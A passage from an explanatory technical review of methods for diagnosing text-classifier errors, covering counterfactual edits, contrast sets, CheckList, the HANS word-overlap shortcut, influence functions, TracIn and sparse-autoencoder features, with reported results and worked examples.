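| Multiple-choice reading questions (RACE) | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

A high flip rate is easy to achieve. With an untrained editor, MiCE still flipped the prediction for 99.5% of the film reviews, but the edits were twice as large as the trained editor's. The trained editor still changed 17.3% of the text, or about 40 words in a 230-word review, and MiCE does not check whether all of these changes were needed. A developer can find out by reversing them one at a time and running the classifier again.

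In real texts, too, more than one edit can change the prediction. For 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits that also changed the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

Most of these results concern correct predictions, since the classifiers were usually right, but the paper does work through one error. In a RACE story, Mark takes a single flight in George's small plane and then jokingly thanks him for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The classifier chose the answer that Mark had gone up twice. MiCE corrected this by removing the joke, which suggests that the error came from reading the joke literally. To confirm this, a developer would need to test other jokes.

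Unlike attribution, an edit can reveal a cue that the text doesn't contain. Ross and colleagues planted the phrase "It is interesting to note that" near the correct answer in 10% of the RACE training texts. The resulting classifier was as accurate as the original, at 84%, so accuracy didn't reveal the problem, but 17.2% of MiCE's edits inserted the planted phrase. This is good evidence that MiCE can expose such a shortcut. However, the editor may also have learned the phrase from the training texts, and the paper gives no comparable figure for a classifier without the shortcut.

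MiCE needs gradients, so it doesn't work with a closed LLM. It is also slow, at about 15 seconds per film review.

### Polyjuice and the choice of edits

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) writes the edits before consulting the classifier. It uses a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can request one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, deletion or a different quantity, and can mark where it should go. Crowd workers judged between 76% and 86% of the results fluent, depending on the dataset.

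The classifier then labels Polyjuice's edits, and the user keeps the relevant ones. Madsen and colleagues question how well such edits explain a model that wasn't used to write them. The labels are still the classifier's own predictions, so an edit that changes the label is valid evidence about the classifier. However, Polyjuice may never write the small edit that would have been most informative.

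One way to choose among the edits is to look for those whose results contradict the attributions. Wu and colleagues studied a classifier that detects duplicate questions. It labeled "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" a duplicate of "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, but replacing it with "woman" changed the prediction. Replacing "help" with "find" left the prediction unchanged, although the questions then had clearly different meanings.

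Thirteen graduate students who knew about explanation methods studied this classifier. They could see SHAP scores and test their own edits. They then predicted its answers to edits chosen to be surprising, and were wrong 45% of the time, barely better than guessing. In their own tests, they had mostly changed the words with the highest scores, so they learned little about the others.

### Edits written by the model itself

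Developers can now ask an LLM that has classified a text to edit the text so that its prediction would change. They then check the edit by giving the new text to the same model in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier prediction.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. The smallest Llama model changed its own prediction on 3% to 6% of the film reviews, depending on the prompt. The largest model in each family did so on 82% to 96% of the reviews and 87% to 95% of the sentence pairs. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

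The researchers also tried asking the model to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. In most settings, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. Compared with the plain prompt, the edits changed the prediction more often in 11 of the 20 settings and less often in nine, including all six that involved the three largest Qwen models.

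A successful edit may also be much larger than necessary. With ordinary text, nobody knows the smallest edit that would work. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using short descriptions with two to four features, such as a house's area and number of bedrooms. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so they could get the model's prediction for every one and find the smallest change that worked.

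The seven models tested, including GPT-4.1 and o3, usually succeeded in changing their predictions, but with needlessly large edits. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet on the house-price task it overshot by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance between two descriptions. When it had to make a cheap house expensive, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 3% of the edits were the smallest possible.

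Asking for the smallest edit caused the opposite problem. On an income-prediction task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36% because the models changed too little. The share of edits that were the smallest possible rose to 15%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. For one model, 91.4% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt, so random variation in the predictions doesn't explain the failures.

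These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at predicting their own behaviour. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did much better. The two studies used different measures, and an edit can flip the prediction and leave most of the text intact without being the smallest edit that would flip it. Neither study separated out the results for wrong predictions. For now, LLMs are more useful for suggesting edits than for judging them, and developers should run every suggestion through the classifier.

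### Contrast sets

An edit to one text doesn't show how often the same problem occurs. Researchers therefore also prepare edits for many texts in advance and measure how often the classifier fails.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to test texts that would usually change the gold label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it labels every text in it correctly. The experts did not see any model's predictions while editing, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks.

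They did this for ten datasets. BERT was 84.2% accurate on 488 edited IMDB reviews, compared with 93.8% on the original test, and was consistent on 77.8% of the pairs. People scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and its consistency was 59%.

The IMDB figures also suggest that BERT usually failed by not reacting to the edit, just as the constructed classifier fails to react when "slow" and "superb" change places. If BERT's accuracy on the 488 originals was close to 93.8%, its two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22%. This is nearly the same as the 22.2% of pairs with at least one error, so BERT got almost no pair entirely wrong. Each pair contains a positive and a negative review, so when BERT got only one right, it must have given both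 the same label.

Writing an edit took one to three minutes for most of the datasets. Polyjuice can reduce this work by generating the edits, so that people only have to label them. One model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.9% on a sentiment test that Wu and colleagues built this way. The drop was similar to the one on the experts' IMDB edits.

### CheckList

CheckList, from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrows from the way programmers test software. Developers list the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and write up to three types of test for each:

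- A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels, often generated from a template such as "I didn't love the [food/flight/service]".
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the prediction a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

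The last two types compare predictions before and after a change, so they don't need gold labels. The table gives failure rates for three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, and for BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
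| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Invariance: different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Invariance: random link or account name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Directional: negative phrase added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 13.2% |

Some of these problems did not show up on an ordinary benchmark. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. The negation probably didn't affect the label in many of the benchmark sentences, as Barnes and colleagues found in their own data.

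Microsoft's team had already tested its own service extensively, but in about five hours with CheckList it found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate study, 18 people spent two hours testing the duplicate-question classifier. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing what to test.

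### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a dataset that tests for one suspected cause of errors in deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If it does, the label is "entailment".

The researchers suspected that classifiers were relying on three related shortcuts:

| Shortcut: predict entailment if the hypothesis is... | Example where this is wrong |
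|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| an unbroken sequence of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

They had good reason to suspect this because MNLI, a widely used training set for the task, contained 2,158 examples that fitted the first shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it.

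HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, all of which had done well on MNLI. On HANS, the models nearly always predicted entailment, so they were almost perfect on the half where the shortcuts work, but usually scored below 10% on the other. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

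Crowd workers found HANS difficult too, with an accuracy of 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, and BERT did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. This suggests that the training data was a major cause of the errors, since the same design could learn the right answers from better examples. But BERT had not fully learned the underlying rule. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, it did well on a few of them but scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply the hypothesis.

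### How newer models do

More recently trained BERT models have the same weakness. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times and averaged 84% on MNLI but 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports the same 52% on HANS, and 9.5% accuracy on the word-overlap pairs where entailment is the wrong answer. Training BERT to avoid shortcuts that a program had found raised that figure to 54%, although the results varied widely between runs.

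Small LLMs can fail as well. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored about 52% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), even with solved examples in the prompt. Larger models do much better. In the tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without any examples. Today's best models would probably score higher than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, though some may have seen HANS during training because it has been public since 2019.

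A model can score higher on HANS without understanding sentences better. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The descriptions exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model rejected entailment more often. This raises accuracy on the half of HANS where the correct answer is non-entailment and lowers it elsewhere.

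Other tests suggest that larger models still use some shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from sentence pairs, which should make many of them impossible to judge. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage over guessing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. On RTE, a similar dataset, DeepSeek kept 37% but RoBERTa kept only 19%. Some pairs remain clear without their nouns, so shortcuts or memorised answers can explain only part of the remaining advantage.

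*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on pairs of nested sentences with the same grammar, one describing a plausible event and the other an implausible one. Familiar patterns misled the models on complex questions that required working out the grammar. Models that reason before answering were more accurate, but still sometimes rejected a correct answer because it was implausible.

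### When an edit misleads

An edit may correct the prediction by changing what the text means. The Amazon review of the broken rope has a positive gold label, and an edit would probably have to say that the rope had lasted to get that prediction. If an edit has to reverse the meaning of a text to produce the gold label, the label is probably wrong and the original prediction right.

Programs cannot reliably tell whether an edit has changed the correct label. When crowd workers labelled Polyjuice's edits, between 40% and 63% kept the original label, depending on the task. The edit that replaced "friend" with "woman" revealed something that SHAP had missed, but the new prediction, that the questions were not duplicates, may well have been correct.

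Other edits exploit oddities of the model. If a random account name is enough to correct a prediction, the edit is tiny and the text still reads normally, but the developer learns only that the prediction was unstable. An odd edit can also expose a real shortcut. MiCE turned one film classifier's prediction from positive to negative mainly by changing "7/10" to "4/10", while the rest of the review remained full of praise. Ratings were among the items that MiCE changed unusually often across 902 small edits, so the classifier relied on them in other reviews too.

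The same check can also disprove a pattern that a developer would otherwise investigate after seeing it in a single text. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier wrongly predicted a contradiction when the hypothesis contained "isn't" but not when it contained "is not". Across 895 sentence pairs, however, the two forms changed the prediction about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases. Replacing "the" or "a" with "no" changed it in 92.8%.

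Planned tests avoid this mistake, but they find only the failures that their writers thought of. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near a given text, but never that it is right. People who write edits by hand also tend to repeat the same kinds of change, so they may turn "great" into "not great" but never think of changing "great for kids" to "great for no one". *AutoCAD* (2022) warns that this lack of variety can introduce new shortcuts if developers train on the edits. Passing every test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is reliable, and developers also need methods that search for groups of errors without requiring anyone to specify in advance what the texts have in common.

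## Which training examples led to the error

Attributions and edits can show that the word "slow" caused the classifier to mislabel the review "Slow start, but a superb ending", but not why the classifier gives "slow" a weight of −2.0. It learned that weight from its training reviews, so a developer has to look there for the source of the error. Because there are thousands of reviews, the developer first needs an estimate of each one's influence, meaning its effect on this one prediction.

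### Influence functions

We could remove one training review, train the classifier again and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 reviews would take 10,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates this change without retraining.

The method works with the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. For a classifier, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the gold label. The constructed classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.31, so its loss on the review is 1.17. The influence of a training example z on this loss is:

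influence(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence score of a training example z is the rate at which the loss on the misclassified text changes as z's weight in training increases slightly. A positive score means z makes the error worse. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes the loss by about −influence(z) / n.

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z. It contains one number per weight, which shows how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. ∇L(test) is the gradient for the misclassified text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change in the weights that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on the misclassified text, whereas if they point in opposite directions, the same change raises it.

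H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. If 100 similar training reviews contain "slow" and one is removed, the other 99 keep the word's weight almost unchanged. If only ten reviews contain the word, removing one moves its weight about ten times as far.

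Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a logistic regression model that had misclassified a handwritten digit. They took the 500 training images with the most influence on this error, retrained the model without each one in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

The theory behind the formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can meet both conditions, but neural networks generally meet neither. Their Hessians are also enormous. BERT's full Hessian would take up about 12 petabytes, according to Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. Software therefore approximates the calculation, often for only the last few layers.

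### TracIn

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that developers save during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the two gradients together, number by number, and adds up the results:

TracIn(z) = Σ over checkpoints: step size × ∇L(z) · ∇L(test)

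The step size controls how far the weights move at each training step. A positive score means that training on z reduced the loss on the misclassified text, so the sign is the opposite of the one in Koh and Liang's formula.

For a bag of words, the gradient is simple. It is the classifier's error, P(positive) minus 1 for a positive review or minus 0 for a negative one, multiplied by the count of each word. Suppose that at a checkpoint near the end of training, "slow" has a weight of −2.2 and "superb" a weight of +1.4, while the bias stays fixed at 0. The misclassified review again has a logit of −0.8, so its error is 0.31 − 1 = −0.69. The training review "Slow and shapeless", with the gold label negative, has a logit of −2.2 and a P(positive) of 0.10, so its error is 0.10. The two reviews share only the word "slow", which gives:

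−0.69 × 0.10 × 1 = −0.069

The product is negative, so a training step on "Slow and shapeless" makes the error worse. With a step size of 0.1, the step lowers the weight of "slow" from −2.20 to −2.21 and raises the loss on the misclassified review by about 0.007. One such step has little effect, but many similar reviews over many steps could produce the error.

Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents". They looked at the opponents for a Wikipedia article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president, which their classifier had correctly labeled as an office holder. The strongest opponents included articles about a Polish poet and an American pop singer, both labeled as artists although they were also politicians. A developer could check these examples first if the classifier started to label politicians as artists.

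Some researchers use the loss for the predicted label instead of the gold one, which reverses the signs of the scores when the prediction is wrong. The misclassified review's error becomes 0.31 − 0 = 0.31, and "Slow and shapeless" scores +0.031 because it supports the wrong prediction. Anyone reading a list of "helpful" examples needs to know which loss the software used.

TracIn also handles duplicates better than influence functions. If the training data contains two copies of a harmful review, removing one changes little, just as deleting "dull" from "dull and boring" left the logit unchanged. Influence functions estimate the effect of such a removal, so they can give both copies low scores, while TracIn counts every training step on either copy. However, TracIn needs saved checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few of them may make the scores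 less accurate.

### Nearest neighbours

A simpler approach is to find the training texts that the model represents most like the misclassified one. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) ran every training text through a fine-tuned BERT and stored the vector from its last layer. They then did the same for the misclassified text and retrieved the training texts with the closest vectors. On a small dataset, this was about 300 times as fast as influence functions.

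In one example, a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. BERT, trained on 1,666 sentence pairs, predicted a contradiction, although the hypothesis follows from the first sentence. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all mentioned colours. LIME also gave the colour words high scores, so two different methods suggested that BERT was using colour words as a shortcut for predicting contradiction.

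When the researchers added edited sentence pairs to the training data, BERT got this example right. But it then wrongly predicted a contradiction for another pair whose hypothesis contained "not". This pair's neighbours included contradictions that also contained "not", so the added data seems to have introduced a new shortcut.

Similar examples aren't necessarily influential, because a model can represent two texts alike without having learned anything important from either. Rajani and colleagues therefore removed the 10% of training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random pairs. The neighbours mattered to the model overall, but this doesn't show that they caused any particular error.

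### Removing the influential examples

Two other studies made that check for individual predictions. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and, separately, to decide whether one sentence implies another, using 10,000 examples for each task. For each test text, they removed 1,000 training examples, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence in the original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random training seeds.

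| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.0% (±1.1) | −11.6% (±2.1) |
| Most opposed to the prediction | +0.2% (±0.5) | +2.0% (±1.4) |
| Least influential | −1.3% (±0.5) | +1.0% (±1.0) |
| Random | −1.7% (±0.5) | +0.1% (±1.1) |

Influence functions clearly found training examples that supported the predictions. The evidence that they found examples that opposed the predictions is weaker, especially for inference, where removing those examples had close to the same effect as removing random ones.

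Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared several methods on the same two tasks, using only BERT's final layer to calculate the gradients. For 50 test texts, they removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples and retrained the model. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the predicted label, in percentage points.

| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
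|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.8 | 54.0 | 10.2 | 26.6 |
| Influence functions | 5.4 | 52.6 | 4.2 | 40.7 |
| Gradient product, final weights only | 5.8 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 44.6 |

Removing 500 examples had a large effect with every method. The gradient product did about as well as influence functions, which suggests that the Hessian added little here. Removing only 50 examples often had hardly more effect than removing 50 at random. The methods can identify a large group of examples that supports a prediction, but the top ten or twenty, which are probably all a developer will read, may not be responsible for it.

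Han and colleagues removed twice as many examples but found a much smaller effect, and it is unclear why. Neither study tested whether removing examples corrected errors. A developer can test this by removing a suspect group of examples, retraining with several random seeds, and checking whether the classifier now predicts the gold label without making new errors elsewhere.

### What the influential examples have in common

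A reader given a list of training texts still has to work out what is wrong with them. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, BERT correctly decided that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs were on unrelated topics. One paired "Because you're having fun" with itself, and another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". The sentences in each pair shared many words, so the model may have relied on word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests for.

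To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve for each test text, relating the training pairs' influence scores to their word overlap. A high coefficient means overlap is concentrated among the most influential examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for HANS examples and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary test pairs, so overlap mattered more on HANS.

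However, the coefficient was almost the same whether the model predicted entailment or not. The measure can therefore show that overlap played some part in a prediction, but not whether it made entailment more or less likely. Han and colleagues caution that finding a cue in the influential examples is not enough to conclude that the model relied on it.

They also compared influence with word attributions. The two agreed fairly well on sentiment, where training examples that contained the word with the highest attribution tended to have more influence, but not on inference. This is probably because sentiment often depends on individual words, while inference depends on how the words of two sentences relate.

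### Combining training examples with word scores

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made the common cue easier to see by scoring the words inside the influential training examples. One version estimates a training example's influence, then uses gradients to find which of its words the influence depends on most. Software can highlight those words, such as "slow" in "Slow and shapeless", or count which ones recur across many influential examples.

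The researchers tried this on film reviews that contained ratings such as "8/10". They first confirmed that their BERT classifier relied on the ratings by showing that reversing them changed 34% of its predictions. They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five highest-scoring words. With attribution on the test review alone, one appeared for 64% or 78% of reviews, depending on the method. The combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%, so combining helps only when the component methods are well chosen. Training examples without word scores never revealed the ratings.

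Combining the methods has a clearer advantage on HANS. Every word of a HANS hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so highlighting words in a HANS example can't reveal overlap. Many training pairs also contain words that appear in only one of the two sentences, so highlighting a word that appears in both is informative. The combined methods highlighted such a word for 38% to 81% of the wrongly predicted examples, compared with 17% for random choice.

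The researchers also used the approach to find shortcuts they had not known about. In a dataset of toxic tweets, reading the influential examples for misclassified tweets revealed nothing obvious, but the word scores pointed to tokens such as "@", "!" and "you". Hiding "you" changed 13.6% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, while hiding a random word changed 1.8%.

On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the training examples that most influenced an error often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording these questions as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but it changed only 23% of the predictions.

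In a small user study, nine graduate students tried to identify cues that the researchers had planted in the training reviews. They saw ten misclassified reviews with each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Planted cues identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Word attributions for the misclassified review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with word scores | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

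With so few participants, the difference between the two higher scores could be due to chance. The result for whole training reviews is harder to dismiss, because most users gave up early. But the planted cues were single words, which favours methods that highlight words.

### Fragile estimates

The removal experiments tested groups of examples. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that estimates for single examples are much less reliable in deep networks. It compared influence scores with the results of further training with one example left out at a time. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

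In a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15.

Basu and colleagues tested each network on the image with the highest loss, which is usually a bad error, and on one with a typical loss. With weight decay, the correlation was higher for the high-loss image in nine of 11 cases. This is encouraging for people who study errors, but it is only a hint because each case involved just one image of each kind. The study also used no text.

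Low correlations don't necessarily mean that the estimates are wrong, because the retrained models are themselves a noisy standard. Neural networks start from random weights and read their training data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise by retraining models on many random subsets of their data. If λ is the variance due to randomness divided by the variance due to the data, and researchers average R runs per subset, then:

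measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ / R)

For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so with one run per subset, even perfect predictions would have a measured correlation of only 0.48. For BERT on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, λ was 0.19 and perfect predictions would reach 0.92. Validation by retraining is therefore more informative for this text classifier than for the image classifier. By correcting for the noise, Vary and colleagues also matched the usual accuracy with two to five times fewer training runs.

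Those figures apply to subsets that differ in many examples. The effect of a single example is far smaller, so the noise is a bigger problem. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 training examples on the smallest version of GPT-2.

### A different question from retraining

Noise is only one reason for the mismatch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions estimate how the trained model would change if it had to fit one example less well while its weights and other predictions stayed close to what they are now. People usually want to know what retraining shows, which is what the model would have been like if it had never seen the example.

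Bae and colleagues tested this by making that adjustment. For five networks that read handwritten digits, influence scores had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the adjusted models. The general pattern was the same in a small language model, where the biggest source of mismatch was that training had stopped early. Retraining such a model changes it partly because it trains for longer, whether or not an example is removed.

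Influence functions can be a poor guide to how a model would behave if it were retrained without some of its training examples, which a developer needs to know before deleting data. They may be more useful for identifying the examples that the current model depends on. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this second interpretation when it applied the method to LLMs.

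### Outliers at the top of the list

The highest-ranked examples are often just strange ones. Suppose an annotator labelled the training review "Superb acting throughout" negative by mistake. At the checkpoint used above, its logit is +1.4 and its P(positive) is 0.80, so its error is also 0.80. Its only word in common with the misclassified review is "superb", which gives:

−0.69 × 0.80 × 1 = −0.55

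By this measure, the review is eight times as harmful as "Slow and shapeless". It would also rank near the top for most other misclassified reviews containing "superb". Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw the same effect in BERT, where high-loss training examples dominated the rankings for many test texts. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from their list of opponents to make the pattern clearer.

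Dividing each score by the length of the training example's gradient corrects for this. "Slow and shapeless" and "Superb acting throughout" both contain three words, so they get equal scores after the division. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' comparison, this kind of normalisation also helped reveal the word-overlap shortcut. For HANS examples that BERT got wrong, the average overlap in the ten most influential training pairs was 56% with normalised influence functions and 44% with ordinary ones. For random pairs, it was 40%.

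But sometimes an outlier does cause the error. If a few mislabelled reviews lowered the weight of "superb", for example, normalisation would make them harder to find. *RelatIF* (2020), which introduced a related correction, suggests that people who suspect bad training data may want to see both rankings.

### Larger models and missing data

Recent methods have made the estimates much more accurate when the whole training run is available. *MAGIC* (2025) treats training as one long calculation and works backwards through every step to get the exact influence function. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the resulting predictions of the effect of removing data are nearly perfect.

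MAGIC also keeps the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so it explains the model that made the error rather than an average over models that might have resulted. A developer investigating a specific misclassification needs this, but it takes a lot of computation. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) puts the amount at T + T log T training steps for a run of T steps. For a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, that is about 11 times the original training if the logarithm is to base 2. Each additional misclassified text needs its own backward calculation.

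The evidence for LLMs is less encouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly across several tasks. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark whose tasks include filtering toxic training data, found that no method was best on every task and that simple methods that don't estimate influence were sometimes good enough.

Checking the results by retraining is also harder at this scale. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for these methods, supports validation with hundreds of training runs, but it offers substitute tests for models too large to retrain that often. One checks whether a method retrieves training texts that logically imply a given fact, though those texts may not be the ones that changed the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained language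 models from scratch without the top-ranked examples. Its method identified more influential examples than a keyword search did, but the test covered only four generated texts.

Often the developer doesn't have the relevant data. Most of what a fine-tuned encoder has learned about language comes from pretraining on a far larger collection of text. If something in that text makes the classifier mistake "Panera" for praise, a ranking of the fine-tuning examples will still put some example first, even though none of them caused the error. With closed LLMs, the developer has neither the training data nor the gradients. But if the prompt contains solved examples, the developer can measure each one's effect on the prediction directly by removing it and running the model again.

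## Internal features and the model's own account of its error

A developer who has scored each word's influence on the label and searched the training data may still not know how the model represented the text. Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into professors and nurses, and labels a male nurse a professor. The biography mentions a hospital, but "hospital" gets an attribution score close to zero. The classifier may not have represented the word as a medical clue, or it may have done so without using the clue to choose the label. To find out, the developer has to look at the model's internal activations. If the classifier is an LLM, the developer can also ask it to explain the label, though the explanation may not be true.

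### Turning activations into features

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of activations. A single number in that vector, or neuron, has usually seemed hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the vector. The autoencoder splits the vector x as follows:

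x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature, a direction that is the same for every text. Each f is how active that feature is on this text, and b is a constant. The remainder, ε, is what the features don't reproduce. Training keeps the remainder small but also penalises large values of f, so most values of f are zero on any given text.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so people interpret each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. If these texts all contain words such as "she" and "actress", people might describe the feature as female-associated language. Crowd workers found such features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. However, the features left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the cause of an error could lie there.

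### Estimating and testing a feature's effect

A feature can be active without affecting the prediction. To measure its effect, Marks and colleagues set it to zero and see how the loss changes:

effect of feature i = loss with fᵢ = 0 − original loss

A negative effect means that the feature was making the prediction worse. In a constructed version of the nurse example, three features are active, and the logit for "nurse" is a weighted sum of them:

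| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 2.0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Male-associated language | 3.0 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Hospitals | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is −0.9, so the probability of "nurse" is 0.29 and the loss is 1.24. Switching off the male-associated feature raises the logit to +1.2 and the probability to 0.77, which corrects the prediction. The loss falls to 0.26, so the effect is −0.98. Switching off the hospital feature changes nothing. The model had represented the hospital, but the classifier did not use it, which a word score of zero could not show. If no hospital feature had been active, the evidence about whether the model represented the hospital would be weaker, because the autoencoder might have missed it.

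Testing every feature separately would take too many runs, so software first estimates all the effects together from gradients:

estimated effect = gradient of the loss with respect to fᵢ × (0 − fᵢ)

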